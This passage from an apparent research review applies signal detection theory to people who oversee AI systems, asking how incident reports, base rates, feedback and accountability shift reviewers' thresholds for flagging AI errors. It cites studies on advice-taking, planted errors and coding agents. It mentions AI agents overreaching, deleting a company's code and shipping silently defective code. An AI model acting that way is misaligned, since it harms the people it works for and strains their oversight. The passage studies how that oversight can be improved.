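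Another 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant could do things such as spend money always, never or only with permission. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Yan added some people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Among those assigned at random, standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 3.8 points fewer required actions. A more lenient threshold would produce that pattern, but some of these outcomes came directly from the rules, and people saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

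### Accepting and rejecting advice

Benk and Miller estimated d' and c for people who received different kinds of help with word puzzles. Participants judged ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. People who got a recommendation had a c 0.19 lower than people working alone. The difference was 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation and 0.21 when it came with tools for exploring other interpretations. Each of these estimates has a standard error of 0.06. For people who had the tools but no recommendation, c was only 0.09 lower, which could easily be chance.

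These effects are moderate. The model's baseline c was 1.16, so people were reluctant to say a theme was present. For someone with that threshold and a d' of 1, lowering c by 0.34 would raise the hit rate from about 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%.

The lack of a significant effect on d' is weaker evidence. The standard error of d' was probably around 0.12, so the experiment would have missed a difference of 0.2 more often than not.

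We also can't easily tell whether these people became stricter or more lenient towards the AI system. "Yes" meant that the theme was present, so it accepted the output if the system had said the theme was present and rejected it if the system had said the theme was absent. Someone who followed both kinds of recommendation more closely would say "yes" more often in the first case and less often in the second, and c might not change. To express the result as a threshold for flagging, we would need separate rates for each kind of recommendation.

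People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles, which had feedback, and the next ten, which did not. This resembles drift, but it may have been a response to losing the feedback. Benk and Miller found no significant change in people who worked alone or had only the exploration tools, but a significant change in some groups and not in others doesn't establish that the groups differed.

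Benk and Miller conclude that expertise offers no protection. The "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle. They had better discrimination, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold, c. This does not show whether recommendations moved their thresholds as far as other people's. Testing that would require comparing the shifts of people with more and less knowledge.

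The reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* covers more realistic tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It combines ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When people's first judgment differed from the system's, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where the system was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

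If a flag means rejecting the system's answer, the hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.66. That gives a d' of 0.43 and a c of −0.63, so the participants were strict. The paper instead counts accepting correct advice as a hit, which leaves d' unchanged but makes c +0.63, a result it describes as conservative. Both "strict" and "conservative" here mean reluctant to take advice.

These rates leave out the cases where people agreed with the system from the start. If people never rejected an answer they already agreed with, which the paper's own model assumes, we can estimate the rates for all cases. The table also shows how a second person did when breaking ties without having seen the system's answer:

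| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with advice, disagreements only | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| People with advice, all cases | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Independent tie-breaker, disagreements only | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The same people are strict in the first row because they rarely backed down once they disagreed with the system, and lenient in the second because they had also made nearly half of its mistakes. A safety team could therefore find the same reviewers strict or lenient, depending on whether it studied only their disputed decisions or all of them.

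In all ten datasets, using an independent tie-breaker was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The paper attributes this to people discriminating poorly between good and bad advice and taking too little advice. Judging by these averages, the tie-breakers discriminated only slightly better, and most of their advantage came from the threshold. The system was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, so siding with it more often improved accuracy.

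The averages are only a rough guide because they combine very different tasks. In four datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often people switched by comparing the groups. Some datasets also included explanations of the system's advice, in 16 conditions altogether, but these had no consistent effect on discrimination or the threshold.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a language model was usually but not always right. Each of 192 participants answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with the model and then answered again. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and they gave each person three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered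 wrongly.

Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. They were right 71% of the time overall, which implies that they reached the wrong answer on about 18% of the questions that the model had got right. If a flag means settling on the opposite answer to the model's, d' was about 0.60 and c about 0.62. Even this d' may be too high, because in 20 of the 72 successes the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no mistake to catch.

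When discrimination is this poor and the model is right three times out of four, a reviewer gets the most correct answers with a threshold of about c = 1.8, which means almost never overruling the model. This explains how people could talk through every question and still score below the 75% they would have gotten by copying the model's answers. But copying would make them useless as overseers, and the calculation treats the two kinds of error as equally bad.

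Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. They were more accurate than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant gain overall. Those who read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer, and the researchers detected no difference in this effect between its right and wrong answers. The simplest explanation is that the arguments made people more willing to reject the model's answer, whether or not it was right. However, each person saw only one wrong answer from the model, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in discrimination.

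### Noticing planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used seeded cases with twelve raters, all of whom had degrees and some teaching experience. The raters scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each item, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score.

The researchers altered some of the AI scores by at least two points out of five, leaving 26 valid planted errors after screening. They warned raters that the system could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not reveal that they had planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d' of 1.13 and a c of 0.72.

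The agreement ratings also provide a check on this estimate, since they trace out an ROC curve. The area under the curve was 0.77, which corresponds to a d' of 1.05 under the equal-variance model, close to the value from the single pair of rates. Raters caught larger errors more often, flagging 29% of errors that were two points out, 41% of those three points out and 55% of those four points out. A seeding programme that used only blatant errors would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers detect subtle ones.

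Raters seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI system's, revising 21% when the AI score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues interpret this as recognising problems without acting on them, but the low revision rate is poor evidence for that. The raters had already scored each video, and someone who sees a bad AI score has no reason to change a good score of their own.

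The study measured private disagreement, which has no consequences for the rater. A safety reviewer who flags an action may delay a colleague's work or have to explain the decision, and so could well require more evidence first. To find its reviewers' operating threshold, an organisation has to measure their actual decisions to stop an action.

The labels are somewhat doubtful because the researcher who decided the correct scores had read the AI system's comments. However, the area under the curve stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 when Dong and colleagues set the correct scores in four other ways, including using averages of the raters' own first scores. The small number of videos is a greater limitation.

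### Reviewing after information about failures

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that gave incident reports to people reviewing AI outputs and then measured both their discrimination and threshold. Older or less visible work may exist. The closest experiments changed what people knew before reviewing, or let them experience a failure.

In *Humans supervising artificial intelligence*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2024) used signal detection theory to study people checking information that an AI system had extracted. One online experiment varied the information people received before they started looking for errors, and a second varied how the extracted information appeared during the task. They reported that both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. The first experiment is relevant because reviewers would also read an incident report beforehand.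 But the effect could have been on discrimination, the threshold or both, so we can't use this finding to predict how an incident report would affect reviewers.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied conditions closer to those after an incident. They asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed the supplied checks on another, and contained a defect that the checks did not catch on the third. In a billing task, for example, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

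On average, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before seeing the agent visibly fail (39%) as after (40%). But when the silent defect came immediately after the failure, they fixed 12 of 24, compared with one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Perhaps the failure made people more suspicious and one success was enough to reassure them. The difference had a p-value of 0.046 in a permutation test, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the defects, which had success rates from 8% to 75%. But only six people contributed to the group with a task in between, so the result is suggestive at best.

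Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. This feedback was a kind of incident report, but it covered the participants' own work and included successes. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks on about nine in ten of these tasks in both rounds, but the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. They may have learned what to look for, but they had also had more practice, and the experiment had no group that went without the results.

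This kind of review also makes discrimination and threshold harder to separate. A programmer who becomes suspicious can run another test, which may produce new evidence. Greater willingness to investigate can therefore raise d', even if the programmer has learned nothing new about code. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. In Yan's simulation, by contrast, people mostly had to judge the description in front of them.

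Dissanayake and colleagues' main outcome was whether people fixed a defect, which is a hit rate. If the earlier failure or the first-round results had just made people distrust the agent, they might also have rejected or rewritten more of its correct code. Counting how often people judged working code faulty in the tasks with correct code would test this.

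## Laboratory experiments on what moves a threshold

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more defects after seeing how their earlier work had turned out, but they could have become more skilled, more suspicious or both. Psychologists have studied simpler tasks, changing one influence at a time, such as how common targets are or the penalty for a miss. These experiments help predict how an incident report might affect a reviewer, though they don't involve AI.

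### Four ways a report could act

Suppose a reviewer reads about an agent that deleted all of a company's code. The reviewer might come to believe that unsafe commands are more common than they had thought, or that missing one does more harm. Either belief lowers the best threshold, by the formula given earlier, so the reviewer should flag more safe and unsafe commands while d' stays the same.

Reviewers might also learn a warning sign from the report, as in the earlier example of a command that wipes a directory. Their discrimination should then improve for commands that show the sign, but not for other dangers, and only if the sign is more common in unsafe commands than in safe ones. If it is equally common in both, looking for it will make both seem more dangerous, which will look like a stricter threshold.

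A report could also make a reviewer more lenient. After reading about the loss of an entire codebase, the reviewer might consider it trivial for an agent to overwrite one configuration file and let it pass.

| What the report changes | Threshold | Discrimination | Where the change should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed base rate | Stricter | Same | Any failure that now seems more common |
| Felt cost of a miss | Stricter | Same | Any failure that now seems more harmful |
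| Knowledge of a warning sign | Same for safe cases, though c falls somewhat | Better | Only failures that show the sign |
| Standard of comparison | More lenient | About the same | Mild and borderline cases |

One report could have several of these effects at once. If it made misses seem worse but also made mild cases look acceptable, c might not change.

Beliefs about base rates and beliefs about the consequences of errors are hard to tell apart because they have the same effect on c. An organisation could ask reviewers how likely a command is to be unsafe, since their answer should depend on the base rate and not on the consequences. But *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which rewards affected most people's confidence in their judgments, although logically they shouldn't. A reviewer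 who has become more worried about the consequences of a miss might therefore also say that commands are more likely to be unsafe.

### Base rates and feedback

People searching for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on this kind of visual search. Each result compared a condition where 1–30% of the images contained a target with one where 40–60% did.

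People were much more lenient when targets were rare. The average difference in c was 1.8 standard deviations of people's scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), which is not the same as a change of 1.8 in c itself. d' did not differ significantly. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport security officers, did not differ significantly from novices.

The studies that Caruso and colleagues collected are good evidence that base rates move thresholds, though the average shift is probably too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, perhaps because small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get the data they needed for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results.

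The shift grew roughly linearly with the difference in base rates, by about 0.05 standard deviations per percentage point. This trend may not describe how reviewers respond to changes in very low base rates. Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 1.37 learns that 2% of commands are unsafe, not 1%. The odds have doubled, so the reviewer has reason to lower c by about 0.5, but the linear trend implies a shift of only about 0.05. The meta-analysis can't show which prediction is better, because every result compares a low base rate with one near 50%, and few studies used base rates below 1%.

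Shifts were about one standard deviation larger (95% interval 0.1 to 1.9) in studies where people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that people were right to pass an image, which probably reinforces their expectation that the next one will be harmless too. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, but an experiment that assigned feedback at random found a similar pattern.

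In that experiment, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked people to compare a person's face with the photograph on an ID. Each participant saw 100 IDs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were fake. There were three versions of the experiment, with 78, 704 and 1,462 participants, including bouncers, bartenders, police officers and security guards. If a flag means rejecting an ID, people were the most lenient when 10% were fake and the strictest when 90% were. (The paper's own criterion runs the other way, so a higher value means stricter.)

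Feedback generally made these differences larger. In the third version, feedback had the most effect when 90% of IDs were fake, and it made people stricter. An incident report would push someone in the same direction if they concluded from it that failures were common.

Professionals followed the same pattern as everyone else. They see few fake IDs at work, but they don't seem to have expected few in the experiment. However, they came from a survey panel and reported their own occupations, so some may have had less relevant experience than they claimed.

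Discrimination, measured by d', was lower in the first two versions when either kind of ID was rare, and in the third when fakes were rare. This seems to contradict the prediction that base rates do not affect d', but the correction for extreme scores may be partly responsible. The paper describes replacing a rate of 1 with 1 − 2/N, where N is the number of IDs of that kind. Someone who caught all ten fakes would therefore get a hit rate of 80%, and someone who caught all 50 would get 96%. The correction alone would make their d' values differ by 0.9.

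Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments in which feedback was one-sided, as it is in incident reports. Schwark and colleagues told people searching for rare targets that they had missed some when there had been nothing to find, and the participants became stricter. Kunar and colleagues gave people in a simulated breast-screening task exaggerated feedback that emphasised misses, and the participants became too strict, the reverse of what usually happens when targets are rare.

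A brief block of images with many targets and feedback can also make people stricter, and the change persists when targets become rare again. In ID checking, though, Weatherford and colleagues note that people have kept accepting too many fakes despite such blocks and warnings about errors. Reminding people that misses happen may not be enough if they still expect nearly every case to be harmless.

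### Costs and instructions

In experiments, people adjust their thresholds in response to payoffs, but less than they should. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 319 people judged which of two squares contained more dots. On some trials, a cue marked one side as three times as likely to be correct. On others, it marked one side as worth three points if correct, compared with one point for the other. Someone who believes the cue and wants to earn as many points as possible should use the same threshold in both cases.

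The median threshold moved 70–79% of the way to the best position after a cue about likelihood, but only 28–41% of the way after a cue about points. The favoured side was correct on only 66% of the trials with a likelihood cue, so people shifted less than the cue justified but more than the true frequencies warranted. They received no feedback that could have shown them this.

Discrimination also seemed to fall when people moved their thresholds, especially after the cues about likelihood. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to random variation in where people place an off-center threshold. This is another way a change in threshold can look like a loss of discrimination.

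Losing points in an online game is far less serious than an agent destroying a company's files. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, described more serious consequences to their participants. In their first experiment, 112 students memorised 70 computer-generated "suspicious" people, then went on a simulated security patrol and decided whether each person they met was one of the 70. In some blocks, the people they flagged would only be questioned and searched, and the instructions said it was very important not to miss anyone suspicious. In others, the people they flagged would be hunted down and probably injured, and the instructions said it was very important not to flag anyone innocent.

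The people looked so alike that d' was only about 0.13. Students who took the instructions seriously should therefore have flagged nearly everyone in the first kind of block and almost nobody in the second. For comparison, the same students did a version without the story, in which they knew that either 70% or 30% of the people they saw were from the original list. These were the average values of c:

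| | Blocks that called for strictness | Blocks that called for leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol, no feedback | −0.46 | 0.26 |
| Patrol, with feedback | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| Base rates, no feedback | −0.34 | 0.27 |
| Base rates, with feedback | −0.59 | 0.69 |

Students shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Without feedback, they missed 31% of the suspicious people in blocks where the instructions treated a miss as unacceptable. Feedback increased the miss rate by about ten percentage points, even though each miss produced a red message telling the student not to miss anyone suspicious.

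Kantner and colleagues think this happened because the feedback also revealed that only 30% of the people on patrol were suspicious. In a second experiment, where half were suspicious, students who got feedback missed 22–25% of the suspicious people, compared with 31–32% for students who didn't. This supports the explanation, although the comparison between experiments involves different groups of students.

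It may also explain why feedback about misses made people stricter in the studies by Schwark and Kunar, where false or exaggerated feedback made misses seem common. The messages on the patrol were emphatic but accurate, and the frequencies they revealed seem to have mattered more than their tone. If an organisation circulates an alarming incident report and then gives reviewers accurate feedback on every decision, the feedback might undo the report's effect.

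Paying students did not solve the problem either. In the second experiment, some students earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 20 cents for each error of the more serious kind. When misses were the costly error, a student who flagged everyone would have earned an average of 5 cents per decision. Judging by the average results, students who received no feedback earned roughly half that. Their thresholds shifted about as far as those of students who were given only the patrol story or the base rates. In the dots experiment, by contrast, information about likelihood had a much larger effect than rewards.

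Kantner and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to stop relying on the evidence they have, even when it is almost worthless. In a third experiment, students went on patrol without having seen the list of suspicious people, so they had no memory to rely on. This reduced the serious errors only modestly.

The same reluctance could matter a lot in AI review. If an agent's commands become too complicated for a reviewer to judge, the best response to a serious incident may be to stop every command until someone can investigate. These results suggest that many reviewers would keep trying to pick out the bad ones instead.

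### Standards that shift with the examples

In visual search, people usually become less willing to report a target as targets become rarer. Levari and colleagues (2018) found the opposite when they asked participants which dots were blue in a series ranging from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some of the purple ones blue. If calling a dot blue counts as flagging it, their threshold became stricter, and they flagged dots they would previously have passed. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change, and it can also affect judgments such as whether a face looks threatening.

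Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between these results. According to Caruso and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment and found that people's concept of the rare category widened without feedback and narrowed with it. The widening may occur because people who keep answering "no" without learning whether they are right begin to doubt their idea of what they are looking for.

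Later studies suggest that the effect is limited. It was weak when people classified skin lesions without feedback. In studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells, people without feedback did not become reliably stricter as targets became rarer, but they did avoid the leniency that appeared with feedback. The widening of concepts may therefore depend on a smooth range of cases with no obvious boundary, such as the range from blue to purple.

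In some AI review, there is no sharp line between a chatbot answer that is slightly too helpful about a dangerous topic and one that is acceptable. If a developer improves the model and clearly harmful answers become rare, reviewers who get no feedback might start to flag milder ones, even if they have read nothing about an incident. If the developer made these improvements in response to an incident, it would be easy to mistakenly credit the incident report with making reviewers stricter.

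The idea that a severe example makes mild cases look acceptable assumes that people judge each case against others they have in mind. Kantner and colleagues describe the range model of memory judgments, in which people estimate the weakest and strongest evidence they are likely to encounter and set their threshold somewhere in between. One earlier analysis of memory experiments favoured this model over two alternatives. If safety reviewers work the same way and set their threshold at the midpoint, a reviewer whose remembered cases run from 0 to 4 on a scale of danger would have a threshold of 2. An incident rated 6 would raise it to 3.

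The evidence on whether severe examples make people more lenient toward mild ones is much weaker than the evidence on base rates. None of these experiments showed people a single severe example and then measured how they treated mild ones. The training games described next include blatant misinformation, and players usually became stricter or did not change. If severe examples make people more lenient, the effect was apparently too small to outweigh the suspicion the games added.

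### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

Psychologists have developed online games to help people recognise false news. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player poses as a producer of fake news and tries to win followers with six techniques, such as impersonating someone or using emotional language. The theory is that a weak dose of misinformation protects people against later misinformation, much as a vaccine does. Researchers usually ask people to rate the reliability of some news posts before and after playing.

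Basol and colleagues (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, found that players rated false posts as less reliable after the game. They called this "clear evidence in support of the intervention". Players also rated three true posts, but the paper did not report those ratings. Without them, readers could not tell whether players had become better at spotting false news or just trusted all news less.

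Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure discrimination, and an index of bias that runs from −1 to 1. The table gives some of their results, with the sign of the bias index reversed so that a lower value means a stricter reader, one who more readily calls news false:

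| | Area before | Area after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73 | 0.75 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| *Tetris*, 102 players | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| *Bad News*, ambiguous posts | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| *Bad News*, clearer posts | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| *Bad News*, 13,564 volunteers | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

The first two rows come from the 2020 experiment by Basol and colleagues. Players of *Bad News* became stricter, while *Tetris* players hardly changed. Discrimination did not change significantly in either group.

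The large group of volunteers in the last row seems to have become slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones. But the true headlines were well-known facts, such as Donald Trump's wish to build a wall on the Mexican border, while the false ones were plausible inventions. People who became more suspicious of everything would still have believed the true headlines, so their suspicion would have looked like better discrimination. The same could happen in a study of incident reports if the safe commands were all obviously harmless.

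Becoming stricter can look like learning even when false alarms rise. Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 2 lowers their threshold, c, from 0.8 to 0.3. The share of unsafe cases they catch rises from 58% to 76%, and the share of safe cases they stop rises from 4% to 10%. Catches rise by three times as many percentage points as false alarms, but d' is unchanged. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham criticise earlier researchers for treating a similar difference in news ratings as evidence that the games worked.

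Across all the reanalysed experiments, the games made people stricter by 0.41 standard deviations more than the control conditions did. The corresponding gain in discrimination was 0.08. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published test statistics, are about 0.09 to 0.73 for bias and −0.22 to 0.38 for discrimination. This is reasonable evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but it does not rule out a modest improvement in discrimination.

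Participants in many of these studies rated far more false posts than true ones, so some may have learned during the first test that most posts were false. This can't be the whole explanation, because the *Tetris* players saw the same posts and hardly changed. *Go Viral!* players also became stricter, in studies with equal numbers of true and false posts.

Several later studies support the finding of greater suspicion. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) reports four replications that used more true posts than the original. Playing the game reduced belief in true posts almost as much as in false ones, and had little if any effect on discrimination. Another study had found better discrimination among players in India, but it used different headlines before and after the game. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) repeated that study, varying which headlines came first, and found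 no improvement. Players did not become significantly stricter overall either, though those who saw the headlines in the original order showed some sign of it.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), who favour the games, replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general.

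In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds this analysis rigorous but points out that all the data came from one extended research group. If the group's experiments share a flaw, such as false posts that are unrealistically easy to recognise, combining 33 of them doesn't remove it. Stafford also cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found more scepticism without better discrimination.

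Both meta-analyses are compatible with a modest improvement in discrimination, so the two sides disagree less about it than they seem to. They disagree more clearly about suspicion, where the independent studies mostly support the critics. The games probably can make people stricter, at least with ambiguous posts, but it is uncertain whether they also teach people to tell true posts from false ones.

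### How similar the games are to incident reports

Like these games, incident reports show people examples of earlier deceptions or failures, often explaining how they happened, before people judge new cases. Nearly all the examples are harmful cases, so people learn what to suspect but get little practice at recognising harmless cases that look similar. A report with no specific lesson may be more like a general warning. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information made people less likely to believe both true and false headlines.

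The most important difference between the games and incident reports may be how well their warning signs separate bad cases from good ones. Reputable newspapers also use emotional language and report on polarised debates, so players who learn to notice these techniques will find them in true stories too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest this as one reason players might come to distrust all news. An incident report could identify a much more specific sign, such as a command that erases backups and that the agent almost never needs for legitimate work. Such a report has a better chance of improving discrimination than the games do, while one that lists only deletions in general as a warning sign may have much the same effect as the games.

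A report about the reviewer's own agent can also justify a stricter threshold, as in the earlier examples, whereas the games provide no evidence about the news players will see later. However, reviewers might not become as strict as the games would suggest, because stopping a command has a downside, while rating a headline as unreliable has none for the player.

The effects may also last for different lengths of time. In the experiments that followed *Bad News* players longest, the extra suspicion had disappeared after nine weeks, unless people had taken repeated tests in between. If a company circulates a new incident report every month, its reviewers might not return to their old thresholds between reports.

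## Records from working review systems

Experiments usually last less than a day, and participants have little to lose by making mistakes, whereas professional reviewers work for years and their errors can cause financial loss, damaged reputations or deaths. Their records could show whether thresholds drift in practice, but such records seldom include the correct answers. One of the more informative exceptions comes from a health insurer that asked senior doctors to check its reviewers' decisions.

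### Claims reviewers who had to sign their names

Taiwan's National Health Insurance sends 2–5% of the claims it receives to doctors, who judge whether each test or treatment was medically necessary. If they decide that one was not, the insurer deducts its cost from the payment, so a deduction counts as a flag. Reviewers used to be anonymous, but in October 2016 the insurer started a programme in which those who made deductions had to give their names to the hospital or clinic.

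Wang, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, took 1,457 claims that anonymous reviewers had decided in 2016. In 2017 they sent these at random to 58 reviewers in the signed programme, who thought the claims were ordinary work. The share of claims with a deduction fell from 33.6% under anonymous review to 13.7% under signed review. The claims were the same, so hospitals can't have caused the fall by submitting better ones.

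Senior doctors also assessed the decisions on 695 of the claims from each period, classing them as appropriate, too lenient or too harsh. A decision that was too lenient is roughly a miss, and one that was too harsh is roughly a false alarm:

| | Anonymous, 2016 | Signed, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Too lenient | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| Too harsh | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| All inappropriate decisions | 15.1% | 15.4% |
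| Estimated hit rate | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Estimated d' | 2.06 | 1.73 |
| Estimated c | 0.00 | 0.96 |

An insurer that tracked only the share of appropriate decisions would have seen it fall from 84.9% to 84.6% and might have concluded that signing made no difference.

The last four rows are calculated from the published percentages. In 2016, reviewers made deductions on 33.6% of claims and were too harsh on 11.1%, which leaves 22.5% with a correct deduction. They were too lenient on another 4.0%, so 26.5% of claims deserved a deduction and the hit rate is 22.5/26.5, or 0.85. The calculation assumes the 695 claims had the same deduction rate as the full set. It also treats each claim as one yes-or-no decision, although reviewers could accept some items on a claim and reject others.

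By these estimates, the threshold rose by almost one standard deviation. The fall in d' is much less certain. Its 95% interval is about −0.71 to 0.05, and would probably be wider if it accounted for each reviewer judging many claims. By the formula for the best threshold, reviewers behaved as if a wrongful deduction had become about five times as serious relative to a missed one. This is plausible because an internal study by the insurer found that doctors were reluctant to sign for fear of peer pressure, offending senior physicians and public criticism.

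Signing may not be the whole explanation, because it came with a rule that a deduction counted only if a second reviewer agreed. Wang and colleagues analysed only the first reviewers' decisions, but expecting a second opinion could still have changed those decisions. The researchers think the rule had little effect, because disclosure was doctors' main concern when they chose whether to become reviewers, but that is weak evidence about how they judged claims. The 2016 decisions also came from only 29 reviewers, and doctors who volunteer to sign may be more lenient to begin with.

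The senior doctors' judgements are questionable too. In obstetrics and gynaecology, reviewers made deductions on 26.6% of claims in 2016 and on fewer than 5% of the same claims in 2017. Yet the senior doctors who checked 122 of them found no inappropriate decisions in the first year and one in the second. If a quarter of the claims deserved a deduction, reviewers missed most of those deductions in 2017. The senior doctors probably accepted either decision on a borderline claim, which would make the reviewers' discrimination look better than it was and hide part of the shift in threshold.

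Losing anonymity probably has the opposite effect on reviewers from reading an incident report, since it makes a false alarm worse for the person who raises it. The size of the change is still relevant. In the laboratory, people adjusted their thresholds too little when the payoffs changed, but the payoffs were points or a few cents. These doctors risked offending colleagues, and they seem to have adjusted their thresholds a great deal.

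### Radiologists and malpractice claims

The effect of a reviewer's own failure is harder to study, because researchers can't assign failures at random. Radiologists who read screening mammograms decide whether to recall a woman for more tests, and missing a cancer can lead to a lawsuit. *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a US government summary, describes a 2005 study of 124 radiologists by Elmore, Taplin, Barlow and colleagues. About half had faced a malpractice claim, and 15% had faced one related to mammography. According to HealthDay's *Malpractice fears color mammogram readings*, these radiologists had read more than 557,000 screening mammograms in three states, so the researchers could compare what the radiologists said with how they read mammograms.

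AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls* reports on a study in which 72.4% of radiologists thought that worrying about malpractice had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended further imaging, and 58.5% thought the same about biopsies. But radiologists who had faced a claim unrelated to mammography recalled fewer women (8.9%) than those who had never faced a claim (11.2%). Overall, the study found no association between radiologists' experience of malpractice claims, or their concern about them, and their recall or false-positive rates.

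HealthDay nonetheless presented the study as support for the idea that fear of lawsuits explains why American radiologists recall more women than radiologists in other countries do. The idea may be right, but if nearly all American radiologists are worried, comparing them with one another can't show the effect of worry. Testing the idea would require comparing them with less worried radiologists in other countries.

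The study is also limited evidence about thresholds. Only a few women in every thousand screened have cancer, so a recall rate is nearly the same as a false-alarm rate. If both groups were equally good at spotting cancer, the difference between 8.9% and 11.2% would mean a difference in c of about 0.13. The comparisons of recall and false-positive rates can't test that assumption because they don't include the share of cancers each group missed. The study didn't follow the same radiologists from before a claim to after it. Older radiologists have had more years in which someone could sue them, and they may recall fewer women because they have more experience.

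No study appears to have measured both misses and false alarms among doctors after a patient's adverse event, child-protection workers after a publicised death, or managers after a near miss. One obstacle is that intervening often makes it impossible to tell whether the intervention was needed. When a social worker removes a child from a home, nobody learns whether the child would have come to harm there. If removals rise after a publicised death, the records can't show how many of the extra ones were necessary. AI review has the same problem, since a command that a reviewer stops never runs. Some misses are discovered when something breaks, but most false alarms remain unknown unless someone investigates them.

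### Records with an outside check

Breast screening can identify misses better than most fields can, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026) uses data from everyday practice in the Dutch screening programme, where radiologists judge 2.26% of mammograms abnormal. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91. If radiologists flagged one percentage point fewer women, they would find 0.65 fewer cancers per 1,000 women screened, and if they flagged one point more, they would find up to 0.29 more.

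One percentage point is ten women in every thousand. Becoming more lenient would therefore mean missing one more cancer for about every 15 flags avoided, and becoming stricter would mean finding one more for about every 34 extra flags. An AI company would want figures like these before telling its reviewers to be more careful, but it can't get them from a log of approvals.

A measurement that doesn't depend on judgement can also help. In Germany, doctors who take blood samples for the police record signs of intoxication, such as slurred speech, and rate the person's overall impairment. A laboratory then measures the alcohol in the blood. Kuepper and Hartung (2026), in *Observer bias in medical evaluations*, compared 1,458 of these examinations by 14 experienced doctors and concluded that nine of them reported too many signs, too few, or both.

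The count of nine biased doctors is weak evidence on its own, because Kuepper and Hartung ranked the doctors against one another on 12 signs and gave points to those near either end. Some doctors had to score points however similar they all were. A doctor whose rank varied at random from sign to sign would average about four points in each direction, and four was enough to count as biased. But eight of the nine each leaned consistently in one direction, which suggests that their thresholds differed. Differences in the people they examined are unlikely to explain this, since blood alcohol levels did not differ significantly among the groups seen by 13 of the 14 doctors. The remaining doctor saw the drunkest people and still tended to report too few signs.

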